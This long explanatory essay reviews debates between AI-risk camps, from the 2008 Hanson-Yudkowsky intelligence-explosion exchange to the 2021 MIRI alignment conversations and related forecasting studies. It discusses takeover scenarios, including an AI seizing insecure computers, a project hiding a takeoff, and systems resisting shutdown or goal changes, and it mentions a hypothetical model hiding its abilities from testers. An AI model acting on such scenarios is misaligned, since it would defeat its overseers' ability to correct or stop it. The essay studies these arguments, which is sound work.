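# Long Dialogues Between AI Risk Camps, and Why They Changed Few Minds

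## What are these dialogues, and what would success have looked like?

People who study artificial intelligence disagree about whether it will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Several times since 2008, well-informed people on opposite sides have debated the question at length on a blog, in chatrooms, in a forecasting tournament with cash incentives, and in a two-month collaborative study. Most of them ended with nearly the same views they started with.

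The two sides are close on whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict, asked both for the chance that by 2100 AI would outdo human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave 90% and the median worried participant 88%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They disagree about what such a system would pursue. The worried side holds that engineers do not know how to give a powerful system goals that people can accept, and that a system with nearly any other goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. The sceptics expect AI to stay a tool that people correct as they go, or doubt that long chains of reasoning about machines nobody has built can support a forecast.

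The speed of AI progress matters because it affects how many chances people get to correct mistakes. If AI improves over decades, engineers can watch weak systems fail and fix the faults before they build strong ones. If it goes from harmless to overwhelming in a few months, people may not be able to recover from the first serious failure. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a median 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and leaves AI as a capable assistant. Their median rose to 10% if progress over that period is rapid and AI matches or beats the best humans.

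### The two camps

The *concerned* give an AI catastrophe this century a substantial probability, and the *sceptical* give it a very low one. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes two computer scientists at the extremes, Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse the reasoning in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that both men treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

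Most researchers sit somewhere between, spread very wide. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went back to their answers and reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. (Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, which bunched around 10%. Someone who asks a chatbot may therefore come away with a consensus that the researchers do not have.)

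Some critics of the debate object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that this treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how unsure they are and how much their views vary. In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers which one thing about AI worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5% for extinction, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

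Field's survey was much smaller, with 111 experts, but it examined the beliefs behind the numbers. The answers fell into two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a misbehaving one, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. These are tendencies, and many respondents straddled the two clusters. While 43% called catastrophic risks overstated, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

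Field also asked how familiar respondents were with the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different final goals would adopt some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is inconsistent with the paper's table.) Respondents who knew the safety literature were less likely to hold the tool view, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

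The evidence for that is thin. The correlations are modest, and people who already worry about AI are the ones who read about it. Field also gave each participant a short passage to read. Most got a warning about AI or technology more broadly, and the rest got a neutral news article. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. A few minutes' reading is a poor test of what an education would do. A better test is to have people who already know the arguments talk for weeks.

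### The four exchanges

That has happened at least four times. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, and their posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Thirteen years after that debate, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published logs of its researchers' conversations with outsiders. Most of the outsiders also worked on making AI safe, so the disagreement was largely within the concerned camp.

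The Forecasting Research Institute organised the other two. Both included *superforecasters*, generalists with top records in earlier tournaments on short-run world events, and *domain experts*, chosen by the organisers for their professional knowledge of AI or catastrophic risk. The 2023 study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their dispute. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the dates and result of the 2022 tournament, and its later *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the headcount.

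| Exchange | Who took part | Format | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, late 2008 | Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman | Blog posts | A book's worth of posts, plus one debate in person in 2011 | No agreement |
| MIRI conversations, late 2021 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI; Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah and others | Chatroom sessions, published almost unedited | About three months, on and off | Main disputes still open |
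| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, June to October 2022 | 169 superforecasters and domain experts | Forecasts and written arguments, with pay for persuading others | About four months | Few minds changed |
| Adversarial collaboration, April and May 2023 | 11 concerned and 11 sceptical participants | Reading, forecasts, online discussion, video calls | Eight weeks; median 31 hours of work for the concerned, 80 for the sceptics | Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20% (concerned) and from 0.10% to 0.12% (sceptics) |

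### Credences, odds and likelihood ratios

The percentages in the last row are *credences*, which measure how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0% to 100%. Any difference in confidence counts as a disagreement under the broad definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018). The definition is a little artificial, but it suits this debate because someone at 1% and someone at 20% both think catastrophe is unlikely and still have a great deal to argue about.

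*Odds* carry the same information as a ratio, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. A credence of 20% is 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A credence of 0.1% is 1 to 999. Odds are worth the trouble because evidence multiplies them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a concerned researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptical one puts it at 0.1%. A laboratory then reports that one of its systems has been hiding its abilities from testers, and both researchers agree that such a report is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The concerned researcher's odds go from 1:4 to 10:4, a credence of about 71%. The sceptic's go from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. Although they agree on the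 likelihood ratio, the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to 70. Raising the sceptic's credence to 20%, where the concerned researcher began, would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250.

Estimates this small also depend on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside its tournament, and a reader of its announcement pointed out that answers given in odds were about a million times lower than answers given in percentages. An institute staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member expected practised forecasters to be less prone to it, but had no measurement of how much less.

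### Four results that are easy to confuse

An onlooker who hears that a dialogue "failed" should ask what it failed to do.

The parties might come to agree, or at least move closer. *Convergence* is any narrowing of the gap between two parties' credences, even if the conversation didn't cause it. Two people who read the same alarming news can converge without talking to each other. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median fell by five points, but the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project.

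Persuasion is narrower, since one party has to change their mind because of what the other said. Someone can be persuaded, though, without taking on the other person's reasons. A patient who accepts a diagnosis on the doctor's word has changed her mind, but she could not defend the diagnosis to a second doctor. Philosophers call this belief on testimony. *Transmission of reasons* also requires the hearer to adopt the speaker's grounds as her own, so that she could defend the conclusion without the speaker's help.

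People can also understand each other without changing their minds. A fair test of understanding is whether each side can summarise the other's case well, and by the institute's account both groups in 2023 could.

Success could also mean that each side learns what would change the other's mind. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a party's view of the main issue. The word comes from workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, whose method Sabien (2017) described in *Double Crux*. Suppose two people disagree about school uniforms. One supports them because they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes, and the other thinks they do no such thing. If each would switch sides on learning they were wrong about this, they have found a shared crux. Sabien counts this as a success even before they settle the disagreement, because they now agree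 on what the answer depends on and can investigate it.

Beliefs about AI seldom depend on a single crux. Sabien acknowledges that a person may have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough to support it. The 2023 study therefore used a looser, graded notion of a crux, and looked for the questions whose answers, due by 2030, would be expected to shift someone's credence the most. The questions that mattered most were mostly different for the two groups.

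The organisers of these exchanges wanted different results. MIRI published its logs raw to give a relatively unfiltered picture of the debate, and by that standard the logs succeeded whether or not anyone changed their mind. The 2022 tournament paid people to persuade one another, so it is a clearer disappointment that their views didn't shift. The 2023 participants looked for cruxes and found some, though these were weaker than the organisers had hoped.

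### How a reason gets from one person to another

To pass on a reason, a speaker has to put it into words, and the hearer has to understand it, give it weight, and admit its effect. This can fail at any of the four steps. Suppose a builder and her brother walk through an old house he wants to buy, and she comes out thinking he shouldn't.

She may be unable to explain why the cellar bothers her. Her feeling draws on thirty years of experience with cellars, but she can only tell him that she doesn't like it. People also leave out many of their reasons when they talk about AI. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their podcast interviews relied on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Language models supplied the missing premises, so the exact share depends on what the models added.

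Perhaps she does find the words, but he doesn't understand them. She tells him the crack in the wall climbs in steps and widens towards the top. He hears only that there is a crack, and thinks that every old house has cracks.

Or he fully understands his sister's explanation but gives it little weight. He can explain to his wife that a stepped crack may mean one corner of the house is sinking, but he thinks the ground settled long ago because the house has stood for ninety years.

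An argument may also move someone who won't admit it. For example, a homeowner may lie awake worrying about a crack in his house but still defend the house as warmly as ever, because he has already told the bank and his in-laws that it is sound.

Each time, the sister sees only that her brother still wants the house, and she may well explain the crack again even though he already knows all about it. Onlookers to the AI debates are in her position. They see credences that hardly move, which a failure at any of the four steps could explain. The later sections use these steps to locate where each exchange got stuck.

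## Why did the 2008 debate on an intelligence explosion end without agreement?

In the autumn of 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and used it to argue about the *intelligence explosion*. The mathematician I. J. Good had coined the term for what might follow once a machine can design a machine smarter than itself: the new machine designs a smarter one still, and so on. ("Foom", in the title of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), is their nickname for very fast self-improvement.)

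Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, expected it to change the world about as much as anything ever had, and wanted some people to work on making it friendly. They disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%. Those thresholds are odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11 would have raised an estimate of 1% to 10%, the bottom of the range he attributed to Yudkowsky.

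### Yudkowsky's runaway machine

Yudkowsky treated intelligence as a kind of search. He measured a mind's power by how reliably it can hit small targets, such as the tiny fraction of arrangements of a car's atoms that would drive. Natural selection also finds such targets, but very slowly. It produced human brains, and people then built sciences and machines much faster than evolution could. But we still think with much the same brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have that limit. If its programmers asked it for a better way to store and retrieve memories, it could install the answer in itself and work on the next problem with a better mind.

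He compared this to reinvesting interest. Suppose a $100 bond pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has collected $300 after thirty years, while one who keeps buying more bonds at the same rate ends up with about $1,745 worth. In symbols, a process whose machinery never changes follows

y = f(t)

where y is the progress made by time t. If the process also improves its own machinery, this becomes

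dy/dt = f(y)

so the speed of progress depends on how much progress there has already been. For the bond, steady growth (y = m·t) turns into compound growth (y = e^(m·t)).

Yudkowsky concluded from such equations that a loop of this kind tends either to die out or to run away, though he did not think they could predict the course of a real AI. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 more, and grows if it leads to 1.0006. In the self-improving programs of the time, the loop had always died out. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, might make itself 50% faster by working on its own code, but repeating the process would gain nothing. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, improved some of its own problem-solving rules and then stalled. Growth would be smooth and manageable only if the returns on each improvement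 shrank at just the right rate, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that a better program would set off an intelligence explosion. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors' brains, and the later steps towards human intelligence took no longer than the earlier ones. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. If blind evolution reached human intelligence without diminishing returns, he reasoned, a designer with some insight shouldn't meet them over that range either. An AI could also grow in ways that a brain can't, for instance by taking over thousands of poorly secured computers on the internet within minutes.

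Yudkowsky expected all this to happen inside one project, rather than across a whole industry at once, because AI systems of different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two such systems seeing an apple for the first time would each form a concept of it, but in effect they would record it in different languages. An AI could also change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. The improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would therefore stay with the project that made them.

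### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who had already tried something similar. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and carry on in the same way. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had understood the most powerful invention of his century long before almost anyone else, and had a skilled team working on this kind of loop, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

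Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because the tools made his engineers only slightly better at making tools. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, Haggstrom (2013) wasn't sure that this answered Hanson. Writing might take up 2% of the work of research, so a perfect word processor could save at most 2%. An AI's own thinking might make up 90%, but that loop could stall too, once the remaining 10% became the bottleneck. Even if the thinking took no time, research would go only ten times faster. A smart enough AI might find ways to speed up the rest as well, but Haggstrom wondered why the same couldn't be true of the word processor.

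Hanson saw history as long stretches of steady growth separated by a few sudden jumps, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thought another jump was likely within a century, and that the economy might then double every week to month. He put the probability that the pattern would break at between a quarter and a half. In his view, each earlier jump had spread its gains more widely than the one before. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals. Farming spread about half through farmers taking land and half through their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Northern Europe got ahead with industry, but it needed trading partners and couldn't stop others from learning its methods.

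Haggstrom, a statistician, thought a handful of jumps was too little data to extrapolate from, and overall found Yudkowsky slightly more convincing. He also noticed that Hanson extends past trends, while Yudkowsky works out mechanisms and deduces what they would do in a new situation.

Hanson argued that anyone can invent a new concept that makes sense of the distant future, so we should rely on concepts that have already proved useful on nearby problems. Economists had spent decades testing theirs on real growth. In their experience, dozens of things speed one another up at any time, but the total still usually grows at a steady exponential rate. A model that includes only two of those things can easily produce growth that goes to infinity.

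Yudkowsky answered that the economists' models had described only people. A model full of human-like workers who are cheaper to produce leaves out the possibility he thought would matter most, that someone could redesign the workers' brains. He also asked whether Hanson applied the rule evenly, since Hanson's own paper on growth with machine workers dealt with a world nobody had observed either.

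### Down to locality

On 7 December, in a post called "Wrapping Up", Hanson wrote that the main sticking point seemed to be *locality*, meaning whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. He thought this depended on how much of intelligence is *architecture* (a system's most important and least modular features) and how much is *content* (its many small, separable ones). If AI systems mostly improve by adding content, and their makers follow common standards and share it, the whole industry may grow very quickly but no project can get far ahead. If architecture matters most, a team with the right insight might get far ahead of everyone else.

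Hanson thought that even then, one insight would not be enough. He imagined a series of twenty insights, each doubling the system's power and so helping it find the next. Together they would multiply its power by about a million (2²⁰), which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. He had never seen signs of such a series in AI research, where most new designs looked to him like rearrangements of old ones.

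Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. Both admired EURISKO. Its inventor had concluded that AI was slow to learn because it knew so little, and he went on to lead Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found that lesson plausible. Yudkowsky called Cyc's knowledge fake and said he would fear it no more than a dictionary, even on a computer the size of the moon.

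Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about why humans have science and chimpanzees don't. Chimpanzee brains are laid out almost exactly like ours, so Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in design can make an enormous difference. Hanson credited culture, because people with language could build on one another's discoveries and chimpanzees couldn't. Both theories predicted this evidence equally well, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, so discussing it further gave neither man much reason to change his mind.

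Even if Hanson and Yudkowsky had agreed on how local the explosion would be, that would not have settled whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky pointed out under Hanson's post that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't leave one another behind than that they won't leave us behind, and that a society of AIs could find it simple and profitable to cut slow, defenceless humans out of the economy. Hanson replied that the AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would hesitate to weaken those by turning on people. They had spent nearly a month on how fast and where the explosion would happen, but gave this question only a few comments and parts of posts near the end.

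### Two explanations of the impasse

By then both Hanson and Yudkowsky were tired of the debate. Hanson said it had taken more time than he could spare. He ended "Wrapping Up" by noting that most AI researchers did not share Yudkowsky's fears and asking, "If he has such revolutionary clues, why can't he tell us?"

Yudkowsky had warned the day before that the sources of a lasting disagreement are usually hard to communicate or hard to expose. In his next post, "True Sources of Disagreement", he described trying to find his own. He had spent a walk asking himself how he knew what share of the AI problem depends on a few large insights and what share is unavoidable detail. He wanted either to find out why he believed what he did or to doubt it enough to start again. The effort exhausted him, and he reported no answer. He added that Hanson could hardly have done this work for him, and that he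 could not see Hanson's underlying reasons either.

Yudkowsky's post also described how slow neurons are and how small a corner of the space of possible minds we occupy, and Hanson took this as an answer to the question. In "What Core Argument?", on 10 December, he quoted the passage and compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He wrote that evolution had perhaps left plenty of room for better designs, but that this didn't show how quickly anyone would find them. Yudkowsky replied that the passage had no connection with the question and was just what he had been thinking about that day.

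After four weeks, Hanson and Yudkowsky also discovered that they had different claims in mind. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to mean that an AI's abilities would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) in about a week. Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right. He expected researchers to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which its abilities would grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and then grow further. Their figures differed partly because Hanson was counting the whole rise from less than one human to more than the world economy.

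The next day Yudkowsky published "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions without justifications. He said he disliked doing this, but that he and Hanson could only discuss reasons once it was clear what he believed. The list was immediately useful because it exposed a concrete disagreement. It stated that his argument did not need the takeoff to happen in a week and would work just as well if it lasted two years. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for two years. The many attempts by governments and companies to keep secrets could provide evidence on this question, but Hanson and Yudkowsky dropped it after two comments.

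The two debaters seem to have failed first at putting their reasons into words. Hanson asked for Yudkowsky's analysis at the start, got no reply, and wrote his own summary of it so that he would have something to answer. Yudkowsky responded with a different version and apologised for rushing it. He drew on years of earlier posts and kept linking to them. Many of his later posts are careful and detailed, but they explain the feedback loop much better than why a few insights should be enough, which was what Hanson doubted.

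As a result, they had trouble understanding each other. Yudkowsky summarised the future Hanson expected, but warned that he might be criticising a straw man. Hanson described Yudkowsky's expected future as a story in which a few geniuses create a god, and Yudkowsky said that this didn't represent his views "even poorly". Better summaries might not have been enough to bring agreement, because Hanson also made it a rule to give little weight to untested concepts. Yudkowsky complained that if Hanson ruled out every possibility beyond human experience, they had little left to talk about.

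### The rematch

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm, about whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Before the debate, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky, who said yes, and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. Hanson noted that this made him the winner, but also that contrarians usually win such debates. Twenty fewer people took a side after the debate. Some may not have voted again, but the moderator counted them as undecided, and Hanson said it was good to be undecided.

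Both men stated their views more plainly when they debated aloud. Yudkowsky now estimated that AI still needed about ten insights, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He compared intelligence to a car, a single machine with a particular design, while Hanson compared it to New York, which is great because of thousands of small things, so that a better street plan in the desert would not draw many people away from it. An audience member got them to agree that one project is more likely to get far ahead if AI goes from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability in a short time. Hanson added the condition that everything else moves at the same speed as before.

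A few days later, in "Debating Yudkowsky", Hanson listed six of Yudkowsky's reasons, replied to each, and then gave five of his own. The post is probably the clearest short account of the dispute. One of the six was that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, which suggests some general machinery behind them all. Hanson replied that differences in brain chemistry, or clever people having children with each other, could produce the same pattern. His own main reason was that research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements.

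Yudkowsky complained in 2012 about "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a favourite set of past cases and insists that the future will resemble it. Hanson replied in "Foom Debate, Again" (2013) that he took the past only as a weak guide. He argued that dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall rate has jumped suddenly and stayed high only three times. AI that can redesign itself would be one more influence, so without some special reason we should not expect it to cause another jump. Yudkowsky thought he had already given such a reason in 2008.

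### What deep learning did to the argument

Neither debater expected *deep learning*, the kind of AI that came next. Engineers train very large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and the networks learn abilities that no one programmed into them.

Yudkowsky looked back on the debate in a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo. He said that deep learning, and programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go, had shifted his views a lot. In 2008 he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest answer to Hanson, and partly because he was arguing for an audience that took Hanson seriously. He had missed that Hanson's objections could fail earlier and for a more boring reason, which was that AI would improve quickly when engineers simply gave it more computing power. He still believed that a smart enough AI would improve itself explosively if people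 lost control of it. Ngo thought that if someone had told the debaters in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have been less confident that self-improvement was the key to the subject.

Yudkowsky's later account of his own position doesn't quite match the record. He told Ngo he had always meant that self-improvement would take AI far beyond human level, not that it would get AI to human level. But the scenario he called the major nightmare in 2008 starts with a machine less intelligent than its makers, which improves itself to the level of a very smart human and then takes off.

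Other statements from 2008 have aged badly. When an acquaintance asked Yudkowsky whether he used neural networks in his work on AI, he answered "emphatically not". He also listed ways people convince themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to raise money for a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. Companies later did something very close to that, and it worked. He had allowed that a plan on the list might succeed, but the ones he expected to work eventually were copying the brain and re-running evolution.

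Hanson had said it was "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Deep learning is much closer to that approach than to Cyc, whose staff typed in its knowledge. He had also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains, and nobody is close to making one. Yet he was right that an AI would need to inherit much of what people already know, since language models get most of their content from human writing. He remarked in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computation, which fairly describes much of what followed.

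Yudkowsky better predicted whether AI would come as one general system or many specialised ones. He had argued that a machine able to do a scientist's job could also learn many other jobs, and today a single model can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

The main dispute was over locality, meaning whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest, and so far events fit Hanson's view better. By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, which is at least the beginning of the loop that Yudkowsky described. Progress is very fast, but several companies are making it at once, and models that anyone can download are only some months behind. In 2008 Yudkowsky said it would count against him to some degree if researchers pushed an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, with the AI contributing little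 to its own improvement. That is roughly what happened. He also said his analysis ruled out an AI that passes the level of a very smart human and still just goes on improving smoothly. In mathematics AI has already passed that level, and no project has broken away from the rest. But his prediction was about a machine that can do all of AI research itself, and people still do part of that work.

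## What went wrong, and what went right, in the 2021 conversations on alignment difficulty?

In September 2021 MIRI opened several channels on the chat service Discord and invited other researchers to discuss *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI goals that people would want it to have. The participants disagreed about how hard the problem is. Yudkowsky thought it so hard that only large and unexpected luck would save us. When Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pressed him for the probability of such luck, he said it was below 10%.

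Ngo and Yudkowsky went first, typing to each other for about three hours at a time while a small audience read along. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, moderated, calling breaks, asking for paraphrases, and speaking up when he suspected a misunderstanding. Between sessions, Ngo summarised the argument in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected him line by line. MIRI published nearly all of the discussion. With the later conversations, the logs come to almost 200,000 words.

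Ngo listened carefully but still often got Yudkowsky slightly wrong. When Ngo described his view as being that our alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to lying down and dying. He meant only that we weren't on course, and Ngo needed two more attempts to get it right. Ngo also called one idea "the core concept" people had trouble with. Yudkowsky changed this to "a concept", saying he had talked about it so much only because people kept getting stuck there. He eventually asked readers, at the top of the log, not to call any of his points his main one. He also admitted there that he had arrived with guesses about what was blocking Ngo, while Ngo had arrived with questions, so many of Yudkowsky's early replies look evasive.

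### Ngo's question about mathematics

Yudkowsky expected that once anyone could build a dangerously powerful AI, others would be able to do so within three months to two years. The first builders would therefore have to use their AI to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. He called this a *pivotal act*. His usual example was a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he had a safer act in mind but wouldn't name it. Since people can't carry out a pivotal act unaided, the AI would have to be far more capable than we are, and he thought we had no idea how to make such a system safe.

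Ngo hoped for something gentler, such as an AI that does alignment research. He thought engineers could plausibly build a system that understands the world much better than people do but has much less drive to change it. So he asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing us all.

Yudkowsky thought a superhuman theorem prover with no goals in the outside world might well be possible, and he would switch to that project at once if one proof could save the world, but he couldn't think of a proof that would. He argued that the skills needed for anything that might save the world would carry over to other tasks, as driving skills do from one car to another. Nobody can train a system to drive red cars superbly and leave it unable to drive blue ones. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for chipping hand axes and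 outwitting one another, and the same brains later designed nuclear power plants. In his view, an AI good enough at hard science would probably have most of what it needs to take over the world, even if nobody had trained it for that.

Ngo replied that humans have this breadth and drive for particular reasons. Our ancestors had to be active all day to survive. Our genome is too small to carry what our parents learned, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours minds that can learn anything. A neural network trained on mathematics problems faces neither pressure. Yudkowsky agreed with all of this, but it made little difference. Ngo then pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which could do some reasoning without seeming to have goals. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns, and suspected that making such networks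 bigger would not be enough to produce real general intelligence.

By this point Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that a narrow theorem prover might be safe and that a superintelligence would not be, and they were arguing about the systems in between. Ngo imagined an AI that runs experiments brilliantly for a few days and then forgets what it is doing, because nobody trained it to keep going for longer. Yudkowsky kept asking what anyone would do with an AI weakened in this way, and said he could build a very safe rock if a rock could save the world.

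This was probably the most important question in the conversation, but Ngo and Yudkowsky never spent long on it. Ngo said he had no specific pivotal act to defend, felt less expert on geopolitics, and would rather discuss how minds work. Soares guessed in his notes that Ngo might already accept Yudkowsky's account of powerful AI and disagree only about whether saving the world requires AI that powerful. If Soares was right, the two spent most of two long sessions on a point they agreed about.

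When Ngo suggested looking at what science and world conquest have in common, Yudkowsky said this was one of a few ideas that "defeat my abilities as an explainer". He argued instead that a person who doesn't know what two skills share will overestimate how easily an AI could have one without the other, so Ngo could correct for this without seeing the details. Ngo answered that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any creature that could see to be able to hear. But then Ngo couldn't make the correction without first knowing which of the two mistakes he was making.

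### Consequentialism and the money pump

Yudkowsky called what the skills share *consequentialism*. In ethics the word means judging acts by their results, but he used it to mean searching through possible actions for ones that lead to a particular outcome. A cat does this in a small way when it changes course to catch a mouse that runs left instead of right, though no single part of its brain need contain a plan. To separate the idea from anything like human desire, Yudkowsky asked people to picture a mindless time machine that outputs whatever signals will in fact lead to more paperclips. He thought it would be as dangerous as a mind that wanted paperclips, because killing the people who might interfere would lead to more paperclips.

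Ngo asked about a planner that writes plans for imaginary situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky granted that this would be somewhat safer, but said someone could make it dangerous just by giving it a description of the real world. Soares compared a plan that reliably hits a distant target to a laser that refocuses in fog and corrects for mirrors in its path, a comparison Yudkowsky liked. People who try to switch the AI off are like fog scattering the beam, and people who try to change its goals are like mirrors. We would therefore be asking for an AI that overcomes every obstacle except our attempts to stop or redirect it.

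The mathematical ideal behind this is *expected utility*. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, for how much the agent wants it. The agent multiplies each utility by the probability that an action leads to that outcome, and adds up the results:

expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × its utility)

For example, a courier might assign a utility of 10 to an on-time delivery and 0 to a late one. A road with a 90% chance of an on-time delivery has an expected utility of 9, and one with a 70% chance has 7, so the courier takes the first.

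Yudkowsky expected capable minds to behave roughly like this because of the *money pump* argument. Suppose a trader pays five apples for a trinket on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the oranges for four apples. He was happy with each trade, but he has lost an apple, and he will lose another each time he repeats the cycle. He can be sure of avoiding such losses only if all his choices fit one consistent ranking. Similar arguments about bets imply that he should also weigh outcomes by consistent probabilities. Yudkowsky concluded that training which removes this sort of waste pushes a system towards maximizing expected utility, even if the system never thinks about utilities.

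The argument is good within its scope, but it doesn't determine what the agent wants. A theorem prover that cared only about finishing its current proof could have perfectly consistent preferences, so nobody could exploit it with a money pump. Soares acknowledged that the theorems leave open what an agent aims for, and this was what worried him. Someone more hopeful could see the same gap as room for engineers to choose a harmless goal.

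In their next session, Ngo and Yudkowsky came back to utility. Ngo asked what sort of thing a person's utilities are about, and Yudkowsky told him that to understand the concept as he did, Ngo would need to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One such exercise might be to take a few dozen choices that break the rules of expected utility and work out how to pump money out of the person making each one. He compared the difficulty to the physicist Richard Feynman's story of meeting students who could recite how a certain kind of material polarises the light it reflects, but who didn't realise that the water outside was such a material.

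Ngo was very willing to learn. He offered to set aside his scepticism, asked where Yudkowsky's belief had come from, and tried putting it in his own words. Yudkowsky gave a useful account of its origin. Human intelligence and evolution had not been enough for him to see the general pattern, and it clicked only when he had a third example, from an unpublished time-travel story he had written in which events have to fit together so that the time loop closes. But Ngo couldn't gain that experience by hearing about it. From the outside, an expert who can't explain a true insight looks just like someone with a strong but mistaken hunch, so Ngo asked for a different kind of evidence.

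### What a deep theory should predict

Ngo argued that if expected utility is as deep a theory of minds as Yudkowsky believed, it should have made some surprising predictions that turned out to be right, as evolutionary theory and probability theory have. Yudkowsky offered the Moon landings as an example, because natural selection trained apes to get by on the savanna and they went to the Moon. Ngo replied that this wasn't the kind of successful prediction he was asking for, since everybody already knew about the Moon landings.

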